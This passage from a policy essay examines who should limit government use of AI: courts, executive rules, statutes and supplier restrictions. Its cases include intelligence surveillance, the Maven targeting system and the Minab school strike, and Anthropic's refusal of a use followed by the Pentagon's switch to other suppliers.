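These exceptions are understandable, since few governments want foreign officials or judges examining their intelligence methods. But they cover the agencies with the most secret uses of AI and the fewest outside critics. The Strasbourg court can fill part of the gap, because Article 8 has no exemption for national security, and so can national constitutions, if someone applies them. The Berlin think tank interface found in a study that German intelligence services had been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without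 specific rules from the legislature. It added that the 2023 judgment does not transfer directly to these services, although it offers some guidance.

### How well the rulings hold up

On paper, these limits are among the most durable. The CJEU's reading of the Charter stands unless the court abandons it or all the member states agree to amend the treaties. Changing the German constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. No company or minister can remove either limit, and both apply whichever supplier's software an agency uses.

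Governments have nevertheless kept much of the access to data they wanted. After *La Quadrature du Net*, the French government asked the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, to disregard the ruling, arguing that the CJEU had exceeded its powers. The Council refused in April 2021. But it accepted that the terrorist threat justified keeping everyone's connection records for the time being, and it left investigators of serious crime a way to access them. A year later, in a case about an Irish murder conviction, the CJEU ruled that police may not use records kept for national security to investigate serious crimes that do not threaten it.

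The CJEU has also become more tolerant of data storage, while remaining strict about linking data. In 2024 it let governments require the retention of internet addresses even for pursuing online copyright infringement, provided that a "genuinely watertight separation" between types of data prevented anyone from combining them into a detailed profile.

Courts are better at holding agencies accountable than at acting quickly. Their rulings require agencies to keep records and give reasons that an independent inspector can check, and a judge can strike down a law that does not provide for this. But Hesse passed its law in 2018, the judgment came in 2023, and the challenge to the revised version was still undecided in September 2026. The police could use the software throughout the first case, and the only penalty the court imposed on the state was paying two-thirds of the complainants' expenses.

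## Who limits targeting in war

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting program, on Gotham, the platform it also sold to the police in Hesse. German police need evidence of an identifiable danger before they run the most revealing searches, and a court can strike down the law that allows those searches. An American officer who chooses a building to bomb has to follow the law of war, but a court is unlikely to review whether the officer did.

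### How a site becomes a target

When planners pick a target in advance, the US military calls it deliberate. A target that turns up during the fighting, such as a missile launcher on a truck, is dynamic, and officers may have only minutes to deal with it. A deliberate target goes through roughly these steps:

1. A commander sets the aims of the campaign, such as destroying an enemy's missile force.
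2. Analysts use satellite images and other intelligence to find sites that matter to those aims, and enter each site in a database.
3. Military lawyers and other specialists examine the entries and remove protected sites such as schools.
4. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
5. A commander approves the strike.
6. In the last day or two, reviewers confirm that the target is still legitimate.
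7. Analysts assess the damage afterwards.

Software can help at every step. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarizes documents for Maven, and that Maven can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving Air Force officer, describes Claude as an "additional reasoning layer", which sounds like more than summarizing. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

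How much a person still decides depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the software produces | What a person decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence | A digest of what is known about a site | Whether the site is a target and whether to strike it | The digest omits the one report that mentions a school |
| Proposing targets | A ranked list, perhaps with suggested weapons | Whether to accept each proposal | The officer approves a bad proposal without checking it |
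| Autonomous weapon | An attack | Whether to deploy the weapon, where and for how long | The weapon misidentifies something and nobody stops it in time |

In practice, summarizing information, proposing targets and deciding what to strike are hard to separate. A summary that highlights one site is close to a proposal, and an officer who accepts every proposal contributes little to the decision. But as long as an officer approves each strike, neither Anthropic's weapons restriction nor Directive 3000.09 is likely to cover Maven.

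### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of armed conflict applies to all three arrangements. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states these rules most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of the rules as binding custom.

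A model can help an officer follow the rules on targeting. It can compare a new satellite image with an old one, or estimate how many people sleep in an apartment block. It can't settle how many of their deaths would be excessive in an attack on a radar station, because that is a moral judgment that somebody has to answer for. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* that the law presupposes this kind of human judgment, although it does not explicitly ban autonomous weapons. They think language models should probably be "nowhere near a targeting decision loop". This seems too strong when an analyst uses a model to search foreign websites, since the analyst may find a school that colleagues missed.

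Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use. Dorsey and colleagues point out that only some states carry out these reviews, and that the reviews vary in rigor and openness. The Pentagon conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own policy, but targeting software may not count as a weapon.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

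The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump banned Anthropic's products. According to the Washington Institute, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, said that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. But he added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

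Approvals for a thousand targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds, may each have taken longer than that, because many people worked at once and analysts had listed many of the fixed sites years earlier. The check just before the strike is more likely to be rushed. Suppose a staff working 12 hours a day has two days to recheck 1,000 targets. Two thousand people could spend 48 hours of labor on each target, but 20 people could spend only 29 minutes. The loss of scrutiny is smaller than this difference, since much of the old work was clerical. Still, commanders can use the time software saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

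Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that officers had very little time to make sure a target was military (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### What is known about the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. More than 150 people died, including about 120 children, according to the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

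The evidence that American forces were responsible is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to use. A US official confirmed to The Washington Post that a preliminary military inquiry also pointed to American forces, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried.

The most likely cause is an old database entry. The Arizona news outlet Cronkite News reports that the building was no longer part of the Guard's compound by 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records apparently still listed it as military. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school.

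Someone could have caught the mistake before the strike. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", to have targets ready when the war began. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said the warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If these anonymous sources are right, commanders overrode correct warnings that the software had displayed.

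### What remains disputed

Press accounts disagree about how much AI was to blame. O'Connor notes that some reports citing US officials list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list, and say AI would probably have detected the changes in the satellite images. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted by Cronkite News, blames both the people who failed to update the database and those who built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal." Baker's account is the most plausible so far. Nobody has shown that Claude or Maven picked out the school, but a fast targeting system gives people less chance to find an old error.

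Officials also dispute what the missile was meant to hit. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026)). The UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building itself, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the compound next door. That fits the theory of the old database entry, because a missile aimed at a wrongly listed building would hit that building. Cooper's statement does not explain why planners aimed at the school.

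The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike, and the White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. An honest mistake is not normally a war crime. That defense would be weaker for commanders who ignored repeated warnings, although lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

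The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but the command kept them. One official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the intelligence after such a strike, but by early July nobody had asked it to. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented and suspected damage control, while another official said the outside investigation had replaced the review. Trump said he doubted there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

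According to the Miami Herald, Cooper told senators that this was the only active investigation of civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions and that his command had investigated no other allegations. Without such investigations, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted targeting fails.

### Whether a human decision is a meaningful limit

In its war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a program called Gospel to suggest buildings as targets and another called Lavender to suggest people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew that roughly one marking in ten was wrong. At that error rate, up to about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The military denied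 using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to verify every target independently.

These methods have since spread. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The Washington Institute mentions reports that Central Command used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and the command has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. In early 2024, after attacks in Iraq, the United States publicly credited machine learning for the first time with helping to find the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. According to Pentagon figures published that year, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts (Air Force Times). These figures are too old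 to describe the current system.

A 20-second approval satisfies the rule that a human makes the final decision. As far as anyone knows, the approval of the strike on Minab satisfied it too. The rule is still worth having because it keeps a model's mistake from launching a weapon directly and ensures that some person is responsible. But it gives people in a targeted building very little protection if the approving officer merely confirms what is on the screen.

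More time would help only if the officer used it to check other evidence. An hour spent rereading the school's old database entry would not have revealed the error, but a minute with a recent photograph might have. Approval is therefore a real check only when the approver can realistically refuse and has evidence from outside the file that produced the proposal. Wei and Shu suggest designing systems so that officers can reject an output without disrupting the workflow, can trace its sources, and must send doubtful cases to a superior. These are good ideas, but at Minab it was apparently the superiors who disregarded the warnings.

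Quick approval can also be reasonable, for example when the target is a warship in open water, and slower targeting by people has a poor record too. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war that began in 2014. They showed rushed targeting and deeply flawed intelligence, and none of the deadly failures the newspaper described led to a finding of wrongdoing. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. AI can speed up that kind of error, and he thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decided.

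A rule on human approval would mean more if armed forces also had to record how long approvals took, how often officers refused, and how old the newest evidence was. An approval rate near 100 percent could mean that the proposals were excellent or that the officers were inattentive. Inspectors could find out which by examining a sample of approved targets.

### What American courts refuse to decide

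In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the U.S. government from killing his son Anwar unless Anwar posed a concrete and imminent threat. Anwar was an American citizen in Yemen whom officials accused of helping to lead al-Qaeda's branch there. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, holding that the father had no standing to sue for his son and that, under the political question doctrine, the Constitution leaves such decisions to the elected branches. Bates found it unsettling that the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap an American overseas but claimed it needed none to kill one. A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in 2011.

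In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the family of two Yemeni men killed by an American drone in 2012 asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. Salem bin Ali Jaber was an imam who preached against al-Qaeda, and Waleed bin Ali Jaber was a policeman. The D.C. Circuit refused the declaration because granting it would have required the judges to second-guess the decision to strike. The court relied on its earlier decision in a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998.

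Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that opinion and a separate one, in which she asked who would check this power if judges did not and called congressional oversight "a joke". The families of Minab would face the same doctrine in an American court, even if the Pentagon admitted that its database was wrong.

### What European courts examine

The European Court of Human Rights examined the planning of a killing in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and the car contained no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed for their intelligence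 being wrong. Under this reasoning, an inquiry into Minab would focus less on whoever launched the missile and more on the people who maintained and used the database.

*McCann* concerned a police-style operation on territory that Britain controlled. The court has been much more cautious about war. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), it held that Russia had no jurisdiction over attacks during five days of active fighting in 2008, so the Convention's right to life did not limit those attacks. The judges reasoned that neither army controlled the area in such chaos. Russia still had a duty to investigate the deaths.

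*Hanan v. Germany* (2021) showed how little that duty may require. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed many civilians, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel, relying largely on an informant, had believed that only insurgents were present. The court found their investigation adequate. An officer who relied on a model's assessment might have a similar defense, so it is important for investigators to ask why the officer trusted that assessment.

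The court moved some way back toward scrutiny in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It held Russia responsible for unlawful military attacks across Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The court considered years of planned attacks meant to bring Ukraine under Russian control very different from five chaotic days of fighting. It is unclear how far the ruling would extend to a short air campaign by a state that does not want the territory.

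The bin Ali Jaber family also sued in Germany, because the US air base at Ramstein relays data for American drones. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state power and a serious danger that another country is systematically violating international law. The court found no such danger and rejected the complaint, giving the German government considerable room to assess the American legal position. The duty could be relevant to AI if a model that helps choose targets runs in a German data center, but the conditions are hard to meet.

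### Who could fill the gap

Weak judicial review can be an argument for trusting commanders. Judges stay out of targeting because they lack access to intelligence, military training and time, and legislators and software companies mostly lack them too. The law of war already requires commanders to take feasible precautions, and courts-martial can punish them. Faster AI also saves lives among their own forces. The Washington Institute reports that the Air Force's special operations chief credits AI with cutting the time threat warnings take to reach aircrews from at least 20 minutes to two or three seconds. But commanders deserve trust only if they investigate their own mistakes, and the findings on the Minab strike have remained with the command whose forces carried it out. A writer for Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm and lacks only the institutional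 commitment.

Others can argue that if no court will review a strike afterwards, suppliers should build in protection beforehand. Suppliers' restrictions apply without anyone having to sue, and they can protect foreigners whom no legislature represents. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. A supplier could include them anyway, for instance by blocking its software from ranking a target without recent imagery. Dorsey and colleagues support company guardrails as an extra precaution, but not as a substitute for a state's legal review. But Anthropic's restriction would not have protected the school, since people approved the strike, and the government had other suppliers. The government said in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centers that Grok had helped enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits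 to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

The best argument for a statute is that Bates and the *Jaber* panel left these questions to the elected branches, which include Congress. Congress can set conditions for every commander and supplier without choosing targets. The Senate committee's text on human judgment would help by requiring records of how a system selected its targets, but an officer could exercise judgment over an outdated file and still comply. Congress could also set a maximum age for the evidence behind a planned strike, require a named officer to sign any exception, and set a deadline for sending investigations to its committees.

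Such rules would have to be specific. In 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and under President Biden the department set up teams to help commanders confirm that their targets were military. Hegseth has since cut those teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). A law that fixed their number and gave them access to the target list would have been much harder for him to weaken.

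## Four cases and the ways to divide responsibility

The best source of limits may differ from one use to another. For example, a rule on the age of targeting evidence would not protect someone whose location history an agency has bought. The four cases below resemble things that governments have done or could do under current American law.

### Profiles from purchased data

Suppose a defense agency buys the location histories of three million phones in one metropolitan area and asks a model to profile everyone who regularly visits a particular mosque or gun club. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and OpenAI's amended clause on purchased data would both forbid this. Google's wording might permit it if someone considered the oversight "appropriate". But a supplier whose model runs on the agency's own network would not see the profiles, so it would learn of a breach only if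 someone inside the agency reported it.

An executive rule could require a senior official's permission for every search, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency required internal permission to search location data. Auditors could compare the permissions with the searches. But a new president could drop the requirement, and the residents would probably never hear about the rule, the breach or the change.

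A pending bill by U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would create a statute of this kind. It lists "domestic person-based analysis" among the Pentagon's "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before the Pentagon deployed such a system, an under secretary or more senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it, reviewed its legality and set up logs for later investigations. The congressional armed services committees would get 15 days' notice before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours after it.

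The notice covers only the first deployment of each category of use, so Congress might not hear about a second profiling program in the same category. The bill also applies only to the Pentagon, so the Department of Homeland Security could run the same search without following it. A new president could not repeal the law alone but would appoint the under secretary who signs the approvals.

### Searches of intercepted messages

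In the second case, an intelligence service holds the messages of foreign targets, including their correspondence with citizens. An analyst asks a model to summarize anything suspicious.

Company policies provide the least protection in this case. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, and messages collected by targeting a foreigner are hard to describe as mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's clause covers intentional surveillance of Americans, but the analyst could truthfully say that the foreigner was the target.

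Executive rules have done more. The FBI, for example, made agents opt in to searching such messages, but another administration could quickly restore the old default.

A bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require a warrant to search for an American's messages, with exceptions for emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) supports the bill and argues that investigators could usually get a warrant when they have good reason to suspect an American. The group relies partly on *Hasbajrami*, a New York case. In 2019 an appeals court held in that case that searching stored messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge then required a warrant to search for an American's messages, drawing on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search a phone that police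 had lawfully seized. A phone is a better comparison than the tax return that CSIS uses to defend warrantless searches, because a tax return contains only what the taxpayer reported to the government.

A warrant rule for searches might still miss this case, because the analyst never entered an American's name. The rule would work better if it also covered the model's answer. American agencies already mask citizens' names in many intelligence reports, and software could mask them in a model's summaries until an independent reviewer approved revealing a name.

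Justice Department auditors or the surveillance court would be the most likely to discover a breach. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that the people affected have "very few ways of finding out". A statute's expiry date matters more to its survival than a change of president. Section 702 survived four changes of president and then lapsed because Congress could not agree on a renewal.

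### Targets approved in seconds

A model gives a command center a ranked list of buildings, and officers approve each strike after a few seconds. Anthropic's weapons restriction would not apply, because a person approves every target. Google's clause mentions target selection, but the Pentagon could argue that a quick approval is "appropriate human oversight".

Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover this software either. A commander could order officers to look at a recent image before approving a target, but is also under pressure to strike quickly. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed correct warnings.

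The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, addresses this situation more directly. It covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets as well as those that attack on their own. Operators would get timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of the data behind a system's output, so an officer considering the school in Minab might have seen how old its entry was. The system would also have to record what its operators did.

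Under Schiff's bill, a designated commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. This addresses Bovens's problem of many hands by making one person accountable, but that commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. An admiral accountable for a thousand strikes in a day cannot have judged each one, and the officers who approved them could be as rushed as before.

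The Pentagon might also argue that its Maven software is not a weapon system and so falls outside the bill. Gillibrand's bill avoids this problem by listing "target recommendation for lethal operations" separately from weapons. But it requires approval of the application before deployment, not of each strike.

Survivors would know about a mistaken strike at once but would not know how officers had chosen the target. With good records, an inspector or a congressional committee could find out. A new president could withdraw an executive rule on targeting but would need Congress to repeal a statutory duty to keep records. The president could still leave too few people to read the records, as Hegseth did when he cut the teams that worked on civilian harm.

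### A refusal followed by a switch

In the fourth case, a supplier refuses a use and the agency takes the work elsewhere, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic's refusal. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. With so many suppliers, one company's refusal is unlikely to delay a task for longer than it takes the agency to switch.

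An executive rule or a statute would apply to the agency whichever company it chose. Switching suppliers after a refusal breaks no limit, so there may be no breach to discover, but the company's reason for refusing could be worth knowing. Amodei published Anthropic's reasons, but a company that refuses in a confidential negotiation may leave no public record. Congress could require agencies to report such refusals to the relevant committees, in secret if necessary, which would alert the committees without giving the supplier a veto.

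A new president could bring the first supplier back, and its restrictions with it, or look for one with fewer restrictions.

### The four cases compared

| Use | Source of the limit | Legitimacy | Accountability | Durability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles from purchased data | Company policy | Weak as a rule for residents | Weak: the supplier may see nothing | Lasts while the company and customer keep the term | One supplier |
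| | Executive rule | Moderate, less if secret | Internal auditors | A new president can revoke it | Every supplier |
| | Statute | Strong | Congress, if the agency must notify it | Lasts until repeal | Every supplier, but only the agencies covered |
| Searches of intercepted messages | Company policy | Weak | Weak | As above | Leaves most of this use alone |
| | Executive rule | Moderate, less if secret | Auditors, stronger if they report to a court | A new president can revoke it | Depends on what counts as a search |
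| | Statute | Strong for citizens, weak for foreigners | Auditors and a court | Lasts until repeal or expiry | Depends on what counts as a search |
| Targets approved in seconds | Company policy | Weak | Weak | As above | Mostly excludes strikes that a person approves |
| | Executive rule | Moderate at home, weak for people in the target area | Military investigators | A new president can revoke it | Every supplier, if the rule covers targeting software |
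| | Statute | Strong at home, weak for people in the target area | Congress, if records exist | Lasts until repeal | Every supplier, if the law covers targeting software |
| Switching after a refusal | Company policy | Strong: a company may decline a sale | The supplier need not explain itself | Ends when the agency switches | None over the new supplier |
| | Executive rule | Moderate | Internal, unless the agency must report | A new president can revoke it | Both suppliers |
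| | Statute | Strong | Congress, if the agency must report refusals | Lasts until repeal | Both suppliers |

Most of the statutes in this table are only bills or proposals, but most of the company policies and executive rules exist or have existed. For now, an agency's choice is often between a weak limit and none. This is one reason to combine the sources instead of waiting for the best one.

### A statute with executive rules under it

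In the most common proposal, Congress writes the prohibitions and conditions, and the executive fills in the operating rules. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, summarizes a version by ITIF's Daniel Castro. He wants Congress to clarify the legal boundaries and the Pentagon to set out a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. Rozenshtein adds that Congress could specify both which systems the military may buy and what companies must, or must not, build into them.

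Because officials can revise the technical details, this arrangement addresses the complaint that statutes cannot keep up with technology. German constitutional law divides the work in a similar way. The main weakness is that officials can reclaim most of their discretion by relying on a vague word such as "appropriate" or by rewriting a policy the statute mentions.

Schiff's bill partly addresses the second problem by requiring AI in weapon systems to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The secretary could not loosen that requirement by revising either document, and would have to publish revisions 30 days before they took effect. But Congress would also have to amend the law to adopt a better strategy than this one, which dates from June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

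### Disclosure by suppliers and protection for those that refuse

A supplier often knows about a model's faults before its customer does. Vincent describes a bill by Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks that would require reports from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

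The sponsors want the bill for different reasons, which may help it pass. Banks, a Republican, emphasized spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand, a Democrat, warned that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

The main weakness is that a supplier cannot report a failure on a classified network unless the agency tells the supplier about it. Gillibrand's bill would make the agency responsible for some of the reporting by requiring the Pentagon to document a system's known limitations and failure modes before deployment. The Pentagon would need the supplier's test results to do this well. Neither kind of report would reveal an improper use of a model if the model worked correctly.

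Disclosure also carries a legal risk, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's trained restrictions and refusals against Anthropic. A company that reports what its model refuses to do could help the government build a case for excluding it. Suppliers will disclose these limits more honestly if the law protects them.

Congress could provide that protection by amending section 4713 so that an openly stated restriction, or a refusal to sell, is not by itself grounds for exclusion. The government would keep its ordinary right to end a contract and buy elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts winding down the relationship with Anthropic "through ordinary procurement channels" with the rarely used statute the Pentagon chose. Rozenshtein supports letting a company refuse and the government switch suppliers, and he cites Dean Ball, the lead drafter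 of the Trump administration's AI action plan, who considered the designation unnecessary when there were "cheaper options".

The government's best objection is that an open restriction may be a sign of hidden ones. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The protection should therefore not cover a supplier that conceals a restriction or changes a model without telling its customer. A harder problem is that officials can punish a company and call it ordinary purchasing. Two courts reached different conclusions about the motives behind the same officials' conduct, so a new statute would probably not end such disputes. The statute also would not restrict what the agency does with the next supplier's model.

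### Replaceable models

If an agency can replace a model quickly, no supplier can hold up its work. Wei and Shu propose converting every model's output into a common format before it reaches military software, so that the rest of the system does not depend on one company. The armed forces would be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and would plan how to work without an approved model. Their test for a system is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

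The Pentagon already supports part of this idea, since it has eight suppliers and wants to avoid depending on one vendor. Being able to replace a supplier protects the government from a temporary veto like the one Anthropic probably had in February 2026. It also makes a supplier's right to refuse easier to accept, because a refusal does less damage.

The common format solves only part of the problem, because two models that produce the same kind of report can make different mistakes. Each replacement would need new tests, which could take longer than the switch. The larger drawback is that making models easy to replace removes what little influence company policies have. Wei and Shu want the state to control "refusal logic", the rules that determine which requests a system rejects. That makes sense if a statute limits the state, but without one, an agency could turn off every refusal it disliked,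 including those that protected people it had no authority to investigate.

### Independent authorization and protected logs

None of these arrangements lets anyone outside the agency stop a secret misuse before it begins. Independent authorization would do that for surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights requires it for bulk interception, and the American supporters of a warrant rule want a judge to approve searches for citizens' messages. The Gillibrand and Schiff bills require records but leave approval of systems to Pentagon officials.

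Authorization works better with logs that the agency cannot edit, because a judge who approves one search needs a way to know that analysts did not run ten others. An inspector could hold a copy of the log. The software should record every use automatically, whether or not it counts as a search, because a log limited to official "searches" would have left out the FBI's filter tool.

A judge who hears only from the agency may approve nearly everything, and a complete log of whom an agency has investigated would be valuable to a foreign spy. Advance approval is also impractical when officers have only minutes to strike a missile launcher. An independent body could instead review a sample of strikes afterwards to check whether officers followed conditions set beforehand, such as a maximum age for the evidence.

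### Company restrictions before and after a statute

Until Congress acts, a company may reasonably keep a restriction as a condition of sale. Congress's silence may support the executive's power to carry out a practice, but it does not oblige a company to help. The company's position is strongest if it states the restriction before the sale and supports an orderly transition, because an agency that discovers a restriction during an operation has no time to switch suppliers.

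If Congress then forbids the use, the company's restriction duplicates the law. The company would lose little by keeping it, and the restriction would become useful again if Congress repealed the ban.

A statute that permits the use under conditions is the harder case. If Congress openly debated the analysis of purchased data and allowed it with a warrant, Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI would no longer apply. Anthropic could still object that the practice violates fundamental rights, but it could no longer present its policy as a substitute for missing legislation.

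The company should still be free to decline, because allowing the state to do something does not oblige others to supply the means. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to keep them from being used in lethal injections, although executions were lawful in many states. Those states could look for other drugs or methods, and Pfizer could stay in business without approving of the death penalty.

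A restriction based on reliability should depend on test results rather than on legislation, because a law authorizing fully autonomous weapons would not change how often Claude misidentifies targets.

Contracts could make restrictions lapse automatically when Congress legislates, but the parties would then have to agree on what the statute covers. A clause that ended all restrictions once Congress passed any law on military AI would remove the surveillance limit even if that law, like the Senate committee's text, did little about surveillance. A better clause would require the company to review a restriction when a statute expressly addresses the same use, and to explain its decision if it keeps the restriction. The government could then accept the term or change suppliers.

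That choice disappears if only one company can do the work. A refusal would then block a use that elected legislators had specifically authorized, and the case for compelling the company to sell would be much stronger. Congress should make that decision itself, by passing a statute that sets the terms of supply and lets the company contest them in court. Hegseth named no use that Congress had approved when he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act.
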